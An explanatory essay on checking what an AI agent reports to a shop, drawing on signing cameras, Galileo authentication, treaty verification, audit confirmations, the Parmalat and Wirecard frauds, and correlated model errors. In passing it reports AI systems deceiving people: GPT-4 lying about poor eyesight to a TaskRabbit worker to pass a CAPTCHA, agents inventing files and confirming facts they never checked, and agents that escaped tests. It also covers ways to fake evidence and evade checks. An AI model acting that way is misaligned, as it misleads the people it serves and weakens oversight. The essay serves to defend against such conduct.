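Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense Receipts* suggests that the practice is much more common. In its survey of 1,000 American workers, 19% said they had used AI to invent a purchase, 15% to raise the price of a real one, and 6% to replace a lost receipt for a real one. These figures are hard to reconcile with AppZen's count, which comes to about four employees per company. Either AppZen's software misses most fakes or the survey overstates them. Emburse also sells expense software, and concludes that AI-powered tools are the only effective defence. Neither company's figures give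 a reliable rate of fraud, but they show that people without special skills now make convincing receipts.

A free image generator can make a fake receipt in under a minute, PYMNTS reports. Schneier on Security's *Faking Receipts with AI* describes examples with wrinkled paper, signatures and items from real menus. OpenAI attaches data to its images that marks them as AI-made, according to Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*. A screenshot of the image doesn't carry that data, so an image without it may still be AI-made.

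PYMNTS recommends comparing each receipt with the company's card records. This also correctly confirms the payments of the 6% who used a fake receipt to replace a lost one, because they did make the purchase.

Leaving food at a doorstep creates no card record, and a photograph of the delivery can be faked. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a driver in Austin, Texas, who accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered, and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door. No food arrived. The customer, Byrne Hobart, published the picture beside a photograph of his real door, and DoorDash banned the driver.

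The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* observes that the fake photo roughly matched the door's leaded glass, the tiled porch and the doormat, but its flat lighting gave it away. A shop that receives photos of strangers' doors can't compare them with the actual doors, as Hobart could, and newer image generators make fewer mistakes with lighting. DoorDash's app normally accepts only photos taken within it, and the published explanations of how the driver got around this are guesses.

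That fraud involved one meal, but false delivery records can be used to steal much more. A former driver pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to steal over $2.5 million from DoorDash through deliveries that never happened (Associated Press, *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million*, 2025). An agent with an image tool could produce the picture without a driver.

### What a signing camera signs

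Some cameras now sign each photograph as they take it. Most follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Suppose a technician uses such a camera to photograph a repaired coffee machine:

1. The camera hashes the image data.
2. It writes a record called a manifest, which contains the hash and details such as the time and the camera model.
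3. It signs the manifest with its private key.
4. It stores the manifest, the signature and a certificate for the key in the image file.

The certificate links the key to the camera or its maker, not to the technician. Makers protect and issue these keys differently. According to The Phoblographer, Nikon users request a certificate through the company's cloud service and load it onto the camera, while Leica builds in a dedicated chip.

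If the technician crops the photograph, its hash changes and the camera's signature no longer fits. An editing program that supports the standard therefore adds a second manifest:

| | First manifest | Second manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | The camera | The editing program |
| Image hash | Of the original photograph | Of the cropped one |
| Recorded action | Taken with a camera | Cropped |
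| Link to earlier manifest | None | Hash of the first manifest |

The bookkeeper can then see that a camera took the original and that a program later cropped it. But the file usually contains at most a thumbnail of the original, so the bookkeeper relies on the program to describe the edit accurately. If the program removed a puddle under the machine and recorded the edit as "cropped", the second manifest would still be valid.

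Anyone can delete the manifests, which leaves an ordinary photograph. They protect the shop only if it rejects unsigned photographs, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. The standard permits signatures based on P-256 and Ed25519, so the shop should timestamp any photograph it may need years later.

### The pug that flew a plane

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, a service intended mainly for media organisations and others who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign an image taken by another camera that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) published Nikon's notice the next day. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated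 picture of a pug flying an airliner.

*Content Inauthentication* explains that one of the camera's features could build a new photograph on an existing image, and that the camera signed the result without checking whether the existing image was authentic. The hardware kept its key but signed what it was given, as DigiNotar's security modules did, and nobody broke the signature scheme.

Nikon then told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because no checker could tell their signatures from the misused ones.

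The withdrawal took effect slowly. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that suspending the service kept new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. The usual checking tools didn't look up whether a certificate had been withdrawn unless the user turned that check on, so Horshack's images passed by default and failed only with the check on. Horshack also showed that other checking websites still accepted the false images, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

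Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one of the main checking tools to turn the check on by default. The camera's flaw has taken longer to resolve. Nikon's service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). A shop that accepts signed photographs should therefore check the current status of each certificate itself, and keep the files so it can check them again if a certificate is later withdrawn.

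### A genuine photograph of a staged scene

Even a flawless camera can produce a misleading photograph that passes every cryptographic check. Its signature covers the light that reached the sensor, and light from a screen showing a repaired coffee machine looks much like light from the machine. A driver can also put an empty carton on the right doorstep, photograph it and take it away.

Signing does make cheating harder. An agent can easily generate a thousand pictures of doorsteps, but it can't put a carton on one to be photographed. It would need help from a dishonest person, or from an honest one it misleads, for example by telling a warehouse worker to photograph the wrong box. An operator with staff on site could have them stage the photo.

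Depth measurements make it harder to pass off a photo of a screen as a photo of a real object. Sony's system for news organisations records depth with the signed picture, so a checker can tell whether the camera faced a solid object or a flat surface. The empty carton would still pass, because it is a solid object.

An unpredictable request works like a nonce. The shop waits until the technician reports that the repair is finished, then asks for a photograph of the machine beside a card showing the number 58213. An older photograph won't show that number. However, an image generator can add it to an old photograph in seconds, so the shop also needs a signing camera and a short deadline.

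The shop can also request a particular view of the machine, such as its back or coffee running into a cup. Suppose the shop picks at random from 20 possible views and a cheat has convincing photographs of five. The cheat has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of being able to answer a single request. If the shop makes three requests, picking from all 20 views each time, the chance of answering all three falls to (5/20)³, or about 1.6%. This works only if the agent that reports the repair doesn't choose the views.

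In 2025, researchers at Cornell University published a way to put the unpredictable part into the lighting. Lamps flicker in a coded pattern that people don't notice. Video filmed under them contains the pattern, so someone with the code can detect edited parts or footage from another time. A shop could fit such lamps in its own warehouse but not on a customer's porch.

Photographs from several viewpoints have to agree on the position of every object and shadow, and a second camera may show something outside the first one's frame. But image generators can produce matching views, so two cameras add little if the same person controls both. A camera owned by the shop and another owned by the warehouse company are much better evidence, since the two companies would have to collude to fake the scene.

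Even ten cameras cannot show what is inside a closed box. The shop could film the packing, but it would then need evidence that nobody opened the box afterwards.

### Where the parcel was

A driver's phone can report its position, calculated from satellite signals, when it marks the parcel as delivered. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time, and the phone uses the signals' travel times to work out its distance from several satellites. A timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by about 300 metres. For decades, civilian signals contained nothing to show who had sent them, so a nearby transmitter could imitate a satellite.

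Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. It authenticates the orbits, clock data and status flags in the satellites' navigation message, as Fernandez Hernandez (2025) summarises in *Galileo OSNMA*. Only receivers that support OSNMA benefit from it. They extract extra fields from the message and use them to decide whether it is authentic, according to the European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025).

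A full digital signature on every message would take up too much of the satellites' slow data link. Galileo uses message authentication codes instead. With an ordinary shared key, any receiver could imitate a satellite, so Galileo releases each key late:

1. The satellite broadcasts the navigation message and a tag made with a key that is still secret.
2. The receiver stores both.
3. About half a minute later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
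4. The receiver checks that the key is Galileo's, then uses it to check the tag.

For the fourth step, Galileo prepares a chain of keys in which each key is the hash of the next one to be released. In this toy version, the hash squares a number and takes the remainder after division by 97. Starting from 20, this gives 12, then 47, then 75. Galileo publishes 75 with a digital signature, then releases the others in reverse order, beginning with 47. The receiver squares 47 to get 2,209 and finds that the remainder is 75, so the key is genuine. With a real hash, nobody who sees 47 can work out the next key, 12. AMD's version keys use the same one-way calculation.

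A tag is useful as evidence only if it arrives while its key is still secret, so the receiver needs its own roughly correct clock. Once the key is public, a recording of the signals is also poor evidence unless somebody timestamped it before the key came out. The same is true of DKIM signatures after a mail provider publishes its old private keys.

### Delayed and rebroadcast signals

The tags protect the content of the message, but the receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. Someone who receives genuine signals in one place and retransmits them from another changes the arrival times without changing the message. Engineers call this meaconing, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA Info Note* counts it as a form of spoofing.

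EUSPA, the EU agency that runs Galileo's services, explains in *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* that the tags make the signals unpredictable and therefore harder to replay. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* that replayed signals can still pass the receiver's time check. Fernandez Hernandez's timetable includes a further service meant to authenticate the signal itself as well as the message. Testing was due in 2026, and the first working version is planned for after 2027.

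The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts OSNMA to uses where a failure would not endanger anyone, unless certified equipment supplements it. Parcel delivery falls within that limit.

The shop has a more basic problem, because OSNMA protects only the receiver, which is the driver's phone. Satellites only transmit, so they have no record of where the phone was. The phone calculates a position and sends it to the shop as text, which whoever controls the phone's software can replace even if the signals were authentic. To rely on the position, the shop would need a device that the driver can't alter and that signs its own reports, plus an attestation report showing which software the device runs.

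Even then, the evidence shows where the device is, and the parcel may still be in the van. A photograph and a position from the same phone can help rule out an honest mistake, but a driver who controls the phone could fake both, so they count as one piece of evidence against fraud.

### Sensors in a hostile country

Arms-control engineers faced these difficulties long before camera phones existed. A state that promises not to test nuclear weapons underground may do so anyway. Seismic sensors can detect an explosion, but they work best close to it, which means on the suspected state's territory. That state, the host, has reason to cheat and controls the land around the sensor. The other state, the monitor, has to decide from far away whether the readings are true. A shop that relies on an operator's equipment is in much the same position as the monitor.

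The mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked on the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Engineers there planned to put the sensor and the equipment that authenticates its readings down a deep borehole. If anyone tried to open the package, it would erase its keys. The host could destroy the sensor but couldn't use its keys to sign false readings.

Encrypting the readings would have protected them from forgery, but the host would have objected because it had agreed to seismic measurements, and an encrypted message could have contained the results of spying. The readings therefore had to leave the country in a form the host could read, with a tag to show that nobody had changed them. Simmons later found that the tag could also hide information, because some signature schemes let the signer conceal a short message in the signature.

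The monitor might cheat too. If it shared a MAC key with the sensor, it could invent a reading that showed an explosion and accuse the host. Other countries couldn't tell which of the two was lying. A digital signature doesn't fully solve this if the monitor built the sensor, because the monitor could have kept a copy of the private key.

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons resolves the conflict by passing the readings through two or more authentication systems in a row. Each party supplies one system, keeps its keys secret and has to trust only that system. A reading is accepted if it carries every party's tag. Neither the host nor the monitor can forge the other's tag, so an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to cooperate. No data has to stay secret, and third parties can be persuaded that the readings are authentic.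 Simmons calls this a complete technical solution, reached after nearly two decades of work.

It is complete only for the problem that Simmons set. The paper assumes that the sensor works and that any cheating involves the data, such as forging or altering readings or resending old ones. A host might instead try to muffle the explosion, in which case the sensor would sign an accurate reading of a weak tremor. This is the same problem as a staged scene, and the remedies are similar.

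The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on many stations in different countries, whose seismic data goes to all member states. The treaty would also allow inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) considers it not on track to enter into force. The stations are therefore operating without the inspections meant to follow up their readings.

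Verification also benefits honest hosts. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says it is meant to deter violations through the threat of discovery and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance. An honest operator likewise has a reason to accept the shop's camera, because it can help show that the operator complied.

### The inspectors' seals and cameras

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains that states that have given up nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and where it is. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check these declarations. They can't watch every container all year, so they measure what is in a container once and then seal it.

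A seal is supposed to show that somebody has been in, not to keep anyone out. For decades, the IAEA's standard seal was a small metal cap that closed over the ends of a wire. Each cap had unique marks on the inside, which the agency recorded before use. Inspectors later brought the seal back to headquarters, where staff compared the marks with the record. A newer type sends light through a loop of optical fibre and logs the time whenever somebody opens the loop.

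Cameras cover areas where people have to move material and a seal would be in the way. The agency's current cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering, and they sign their images with keys kept inside. Inspectors still visit to examine the housings, because a signature can't show that somebody has put a box over a neighbouring camera's lens or cut a new door behind that camera.

Starting in the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined dozens of types of seal, from cheap to expensive, and found quick ways to defeat all of them with simple tools. The team stressed that a seal's effectiveness depends heavily on how people use and inspect it. For example, printed tape on a shop's cartons does little to reveal tampering if nobody knows what undamaged tape should look like.

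The host can also end the arrangement. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. The agency knew immediately, but it couldn't recover what the cameras would have recorded, and it later reported that it had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges. Tamper detection exposes a violation, but for this to help a shop, its contract has to state what happens when a camera stops recording, for example that the warehouse company pays for any stock it can't account for.

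### A treaty for the warehouse

Suppose the shop keeps its coffee machines in a warehouse that another company runs. An agent manages the stock and reports that it holds 500 boxed machines. The shop could copy the treaty design:

| Part of the design | What could happen without it | Version for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure that reveals tampering | The host alters the sensor | A sealed camera above the packing bench |
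| Keys inside the enclosure | The host makes its own readings | The camera signs each image |
| Data that the host can read | The host suspects spying and refuses | The warehouse company can view all the images |
| A key for each party | The monitor invents a violation | The warehouse company's own device signs too |
| Inspection in person | The host stages what the sensor sees | The shop's staff visit and open boxes |

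Inspection visits would cost far more than the camera and its keys, so the shop will be tempted to skip them. But only an inspection can find a box that was packed correctly and later lost its contents.

The shop's staff can open a random sample of the boxes instead of all of them. If 10 of the 500 boxes are empty, opening 50 gives a 65% chance of finding at least one empty box, and opening 130 gives a 95% chance. As with audits of refunds, the agent must not know the sample in advance, so the staff should choose it when they arrive.

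Once the staff have checked a box's contents and sealed it again, they can save time on the next visit by checking only the seal. They should still open a few sealed boxes, because somebody may have found a way around the seal. When one of these machines goes out as a replacement, its seal can show that nobody opened the box on the way, but only if the customer knows what to look for and tells the shop what they find.

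## Confirmation by banks, auditors and other third parties

Customers, banks, suppliers and carriers can confirm or contradict what an agent reports to a shop. For example, a customer may tell the shop that a seal was broken. But an honest third party is of little help if the agent handles the shop's email and can choose whom the shop asks, write the question and see the answer first.

Auditors have a similar problem, because they check the accounts of companies whose managers may want to mislead them. PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed Auditing Standard on Confirmation* describes an early case from the 1930s, in which the auditor of McKesson & Robbins, an American pharmaceutical company, failed to authenticate falsified documents. The company's books showed assets of about $87 million, of which some $19 million did not exist. Auditors have since routinely asked outsiders directly to confirm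 what a company's records show.

### How an auditor asks a bank

Most countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 505, which New Zealand's standard-setter reproduces with small changes in XRB's *External Confirmations* (2011). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023). Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the shop really has €80,000 in the bank:

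1. The auditor chooses which account to confirm. If the shop chose, it could leave out the false one.
2. The auditor chooses someone at the bank who knows the answer, and considers whether that person has a reason to mislead.
3. The auditor checks the address, ideally against a source that the shop doesn't control.
4. The auditor sends the request, so the shop can't hold it back or change it.
5. The bank replies directly to the auditor. If the reply goes to the shop instead, the auditor asks the bank to send it again, and under the American rules counts it as no reply until the bank does.
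6. The auditor investigates any difference between the reply and the shop's books.

A bank's confirmation can be forged if the request doesn't go to the bank itself. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, gave a post office box as his bank's address, collected the requests that arrived there and returned forged statements. He got away with it for nearly 20 years. In 2012 the broker's regulator started getting confirmations from banks electronically, and found that about $200 million of customers' money was missing.

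A busy clerk may agree with whatever figure the request contains, so both standards suggest leaving the balance blank for the bank to fill in. Fewer banks answer blank requests because they take more work. For the refund, the shop could ask the payment provider, "Which refunds did you make from our account on 4 December, to which cards and for how much?" This is better than asking whether it refunded €120, because a full answer would also reveal a second refund.

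Some confirmation requests require a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Silence then counts as agreement, though it may only mean that nobody read the letter or that an agent deleted the request. The PCAOB does not accept such requests as sufficient evidence on their own, and the British regulator, the FRC, prohibits them in audits under its rules.

The American standard also lists warning signs in the reply itself, including a different return address, a missing signature and no trace of the original request. XRB suggests telephoning the sender of an emailed reply to ask whether they sent it. A spoken answer is not enough by itself, so the auditor should follow it up in writing. An unusually high or low number of replies may also point to fraud. If 95 of a shop's 100 customers answer a letter that normally gets 40 answers, someone else may be answering for them.

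Many auditors now send requests through an electronic service. American rules require the auditor to check the service's protections against interception and ask whether the company could override them, for example because it owns part of the service. If the company could, the auditor must not use the service. A shop should apply the same test to a confirmation portal that its operator runs.

For cash, an auditor in the United States can look directly at the bank's records instead of sending a letter, as the bookkeeper does with the provider's website. The international auditing board (IAASB) is revising ISA 505, partly to account for new technology. According to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board was due to review a draft in December 2026 and, if it approves the draft, will open a public consultation in February 2027.

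### Parmalat's bank letter

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, claimed at the end of 2002 that a Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, had €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America. The account did not exist. Bonlat's auditors had certified its accounts based on a forged confirmation, according to a complaint against Parmalat by the American markets regulator, the SEC (2003). Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* recounts that executives testified they had made the false account with a scanner, a computer and a printer.

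The auditors, the Italian firm in the Grant Thornton network, should have written to the bank directly. *Parma splat* (2004) reports that they seem to have put their letters in Parmalat's internal mail. If so, the company being audited controlled the request, and the fourth step had failed before anyone forged a reply.

The letter was dated 6 March 2003. In December, Italy's markets regulator, Consob, pressed the auditors to ask again. *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reports that Bank of America answered on 17 December, the day they asked. According to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*, the bank replied that it had no account relationship with Bonlat and that the March document was false. The auditors could have put the same question to the bank in March.

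Complicity by the auditors may also explain the delay. *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) describes allegations that two partners of the audit firm knew about the fraud and proposed creating Bonlat to hide it from the next auditor. Grant Thornton's executives denied taking part. If the allegations are true, better rules for confirmation letters would not have helped, because the auditors requesting confirmation did not want the answer. A shop faces the same risk if the operator also supplies the service that checks the agent.

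Deloitte, Parmalat's second auditor, signed off the accounts of the whole group. It relied heavily on Grant Thornton's work for the offshore companies, so both firms' audits depended on the same forged letter.

Some outsiders became suspicious without seeing the letter. In December 2002 a Merrill Lynch analyst, using only the published financial statements, asked why a company with so much cash kept borrowing when it paid more interest on its debts than it earned on its savings. This couldn't prove that the bank account was missing, but it was a strong reason to call the bank.

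### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 when its auditor, EY, refused to approve its accounts. The company had reported €1.9 billion in bank accounts that a trustee was supposed to hold on its behalf. The money was first said to be at a bank in Singapore, and later at two banks in the Philippines. Both Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the account documents were false.

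The *Financial Times* reported that EY went three years without asking the Singapore bank directly about the accounts, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. Wirecard had a say in choosing the trustee, whose letters looked like outside evidence because it was a separate business. The bank could see the balance, and a direct request to its head office would probably have exposed the fraud years earlier.

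Wirecard also shows that a letter can come from a real branch and still not be the bank's answer. The Philippine banks reported that junior employees appeared to have been involved in producing the false certificates. XRB's list of risks that auditors should address includes replies from people who have no authority to respond. The safest contact is the department that normally handles confirmations, which the auditor should reach through the bank's main address rather than through a person the client suggests.

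| Case | Where the question went | Who supplied the false evidence | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine | To a post office box given as the bank's address | The head of the company | Electronic confirmation from the bank |
| Parmalat | Apparently into the company's internal mail | Company executives | A direct question to the bank |
| Wirecard | To the trustee, and for three years not to the Singapore bank | The trustee and the company | Direct answers from the Philippine banks |

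None of these frauds required anyone to break into a bank's systems. An agent that controls the shop's contact list and mailbox would be in much the same position as the managers of these companies. The bookkeeper should therefore keep a separate contact list that the agent can't edit, and use a separate mailbox for the replies.

### Order, goods and invoice

Companies also compare documents from different people before they pay a bill. In three-way matching, a clerk checks the supplier's invoice against the order and the warehouse's note of what arrived. Suppose the shop orders 500 coffee machines at €80 each, the warehouse counts 480, and the supplier bills for 500. The clerk pays 480 × €80 = €38,400 instead of €40,000, and asks about the other 20.

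The check works because the buyer, the warehouse and the supplier have different interests and each write one of the documents. A supplier that inflates its invoice can't also change the warehouse's count.

The method doesn't check anything outside the three documents. Between 2013 and 2015, the Lithuanian Evaldas Rimasauskas and accomplices posed as one of Google and Facebook's hardware suppliers and got the companies to send over $120 million to bank accounts he controlled. The companies owed the real supplier money for real goods, so the orders and deliveries were valid, but the bank account was wrong. A shop should confirm any change of bank details with the supplier, using a phone number it had before the request arrived.

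Refunds and replacements don't come with the usual three documents, but the shop can compare similar ones:

| | What the customer was owed | What happened | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The complaint, and the original payment of €120 by this card | The customer's bank credits €120 | The provider debits the shop €120 for order 5518 |
| Replacement | One machine, to the address on order 5518 | The carrier records a delivery at that address | The warehouse and the carrier bill for one machine and one parcel |

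The evidence in the second row would reveal that a machine never left the warehouse, unless the warehouse bills for it anyway, but it would not reveal an empty box. The refund's middle entry is the hardest to get because the shop has no account at the customer's bank and may have to ask the customer.

### Separation of duties

Matching documents loses its value if one person controls them all. Companies therefore divide the steps of a transaction so that the person who approves a payment can't also make it, record it and check the record. In the 1990s, Nick Leeson traded for Barings Bank in Singapore and also ran the office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid his losses in an account that his own staff administered. By the time the bank found out in 1995, the losses exceeded £800 million, enough to ruin the bank.

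In the shop, the agent could propose the €120 refund, the manager approve it, the payment provider send it and the bookkeeper check it against the bank statement. The agent should have no access to the approval system or the bookkeeper's records. It also shouldn't be able to change a customer's card or address, since an approved refund could then go to someone else.

A small business rarely has enough staff for this. If it uses a "purchasing agent", a "warehouse agent" and an "accounts agent" instead, and all three run on one computer with one password, they are really a single party. They need at least separate logins, each with access to one kind of record. Even then, they are not guaranteed to act independently. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July discussed their tasks among themselves.

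### One author for every document

Parmalat had paperwork for its false income as well as its false bank account, and the documents agreed with one another because the same few people had written them. Its books recorded the sale of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million, through a Singapore company. On paper, that company's chief executive was the switchboard operator at Parmalat's headquarters, who didn't know he had been given the role. According to Storelli, the finance director later remarked that so much powder would have made 60 gallons of milk for every Cuban.

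An agent can write the order, the goods-received note and the invoice in seconds. If it writes all three, they will match whether or not any machines arrived, so the match is not evidence of delivery. Comparing the documents can't detect fraud of this kind, though it still catches clerical errors.

If the warehouse's own scanner counts 480 machines and sends the figure straight to the bookkeeper, that one outside document stops the agent from getting an invoice for 500 past the check, however many documents it writes. A second outside document, such as an invoice sent directly by the supplier, also protects the shop against a mistake or a dishonest clerk in the warehouse.

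### When an AI system answers the request

The supplier may have its own agent answering email. If the shop asks "Can you confirm that you received 20 faulty machines?", a model may write "Yes, confirmed" without looking anything up. People do this too, which is why auditors use blank requests. But a model asked for a number may invent a plausible one, as the agents Guo and colleagues tested invented whole files. The shop should ask for something it can check, such as the serial numbers of the returned machines, and keep its own list out of the request.

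The shop's agent might also influence the answer. Language models take in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a sentence in the request can change the reply. The agent has less influence if the supplier's ordinary software uses its stock records to fill in a short, fixed form instead. If the software also signs the result, the shop has a service receipt and doesn't need the model's answer.

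A reply from a company's AI system may still bind the company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. A false confirmation could therefore give the shop a claim against the supplier, at least in some countries, but compensation wouldn't establish where the machines were.

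Two companies may also use the same model, perhaps without knowing it. If the shop's agent misreads "refund accepted" as "refund completed", the supplier's agent may make the same mistake and confirm in good faith that the refund was completed.

### People paid to go and look

Sometimes the simplest check is to send someone. A shop could pay a stranger €15 to visit a warehouse and count boxes, or to ask a neighbour whether a parcel came. Agents can also hire people for such errands through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026.

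Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, handles proof and payment in the usual way. The worker submits a result, and the requester either approves it, which releases the payment, or rejects it. If the requester does neither, the system approves the work automatically after a set time, 30 days by default. A shop that finds an approved task in its records therefore can't assume that anybody checked the work.

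If the agent hires the witness and pays only for the answer "delivered", the witness has a reason to give that answer. The shop should hire the witness itself, promise the same fee for either answer, and not reveal which one it expects.

Witnesses also sometimes skip the work they are paid to do. Process servers, who are paid to hand people court papers, have a long history of throwing the papers away and swearing that they delivered them. In 2009, New York's attorney general accused one company's servers of claiming hundreds of times to have been in two places at once. New York City now requires process servers to keep electronic location records. Someone hired online can have a language model do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in their test had used one to write summaries. The test had only 44 workers, and the share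 could well be higher today because models have improved a great deal since.

A shop can catch lazy witnesses by including tasks whose answers it already knows. Suppose one task in five is a delivery that the shop knows failed. A witness who always answers "delivered" has a 0.8¹⁰ (11%) chance of completing ten randomly assigned tasks without a mistake. This check does little against a witness who works honestly except when the agent offers a bribe.

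An honest worker may also not know what the job is for. In 2023, testers gave GPT-4 the task of getting past a website's CAPTCHA. It asked a worker on the errand marketplace TaskRabbit for help, claiming to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped. A hired person can thus truthfully confirm a narrow fact, such as that a box is on a shelf, which the agent then presents as proof of something larger.

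### Reporters who can lose a deposit

Some blockchain systems release money based on what happened in the world. To avoid depending on one company for that information, they use reports backed by deposits. The betting site Polymarket uses a system run by a project called UMA, in which somebody proposes an answer and typically deposits $750. Others then have about two hours to object by making their own deposit. If nobody objects, the answer stands. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and the losing side forfeits its deposit.

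The deposit discourages lying if objections are likely enough. Suppose a false report about a refund would earn the reporter €120, the deposit is €750, and an objection always succeeds. With c as the chance of an objection, lying doesn't pay if

c × 750 > (1 − c) × 120

which means that c has to be above roughly 14%. For a public event such as an election, that is easy to reach. Hardly anyone can tell whether one customer in Lyon received €120, and a stranger who objects without knowing risks a deposit for nothing.

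Voters gain money by siding with the majority and lose money by opposing it, so each has a reason to vote for the answer they expect to win. That is usually the true answer, because the truth is the easiest thing for strangers to agree on. But a voter who expects the majority to be wrong can also expect to lose money by voting honestly.

In March 2025, Polymarket customers had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No deal had been signed, but token holders voted to settle the bet as "yes". According to press reports, one large holder controlled about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations and its own guidance, but refused refunds. Those who lost thought the vote had been manipulated, while others blamed voters who sided with the majority to protect their deposits.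 Under either explanation, requiring deposits did not ensure a correct result.

Such a vote adds little evidence for the €120 refund, because the voters would have to judge from documents that the agent could have written. A deposit from the payment provider would be more useful. The provider can see its own ledger and would lose money if the customer's bank contradicted it.

### Three confirmations and one shared cause

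A cautious shop might ask the payment provider, the customer's bank and the customer whether the refund arrived. Suppose that each wrongly answers "yes" for 2% of failed refunds, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three are wrong about the same failed refund is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or 8 in a million. Now add a 1% chance of something that fools all three at once. For example, the agent may have given the shop false contact details for all of them. The chance becomes

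0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.010008

or about 1%, which is 1,250 times higher. A fourth confirmation with the same weakness would barely change it. Halving the chance of the shared cause would cut the total in half.

With the same figures, if the three always confirm a real refund and the odds start at 19 to 1 as before, three fully independent confirmations raise the odds to more than 2 million to 1. With the shared cause, they raise them to only about 1,900 to 1. In the earlier example, a single check of the provider's ledger, which the agent couldn't interfere with, raised them to 18,800 to 1.

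Requiring more confirmations also causes more false alarms. If each of three parties independently fails to confirm 2% of real refunds, a shop that requires all three confirmations will question about 6% of real refunds (1 − 0.98³).

It is hard to know how independent such sources are. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program on their own from the same specification, a simplified decision system for missile defence. They then ran every program on a million random test cases.

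Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on roughly 130 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255, about ten times as many, and in some cases eight programs failed together. The students hadn't copied each other, but some parts of the problem were hard, and different people made mistakes in the same places. The programs were small and came from a single course, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to banks or agents, but the experiment undermines the assumption that separate authors make independent mistakes.

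Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The shop therefore shouldn't treat three AI systems from three suppliers as independent, or multiply their error rates to estimate how often all three will be wrong.

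Human institutions can be linked in less visible ways. Storelli counts about eleven kinds of watchdog that Parmalat had to get past, including its board, lenders, rating agencies and regulators. Many of them relied on the audited accounts, which in turn relied on the forged letter. The three answers about the refund are linked too. The customer probably learned of the €120 from the bank's app, so the customer's "yes" mostly repeats the bank's. If the shop can make only one more check after hearing from the bank, it would learn more by looking up the refund in the provider's ledger than by calling the customer.

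## Human signatures and approvals

The payment provider's ledger can show that €120 left the shop's account, but not whether anybody at the shop agreed to it. The shop needs evidence of that agreement from the manager who approved the refund.

### Authorising an action and seeing it done

People sign things either to authorise an action or to confirm that one is complete. For example, a manager signs a refund request to permit the payment, and a customer signs a courier's screen to acknowledge receiving a parcel.

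An authorisation comes before the action, so it can't be evidence that the action happened. But if a report reads "refund approved and processed" and has the manager's signature attached, readers can easily assume that the signature confirms both the approval and the processing.

A signature on delivery confirms that a parcel arrived, but not that the shop had agreed to send it. Customers also usually sign before they open the box, so the signature doesn't confirm what was inside. A signature drawn on a courier's screen uses no cryptographic key, so anyone holding the screen can make one.

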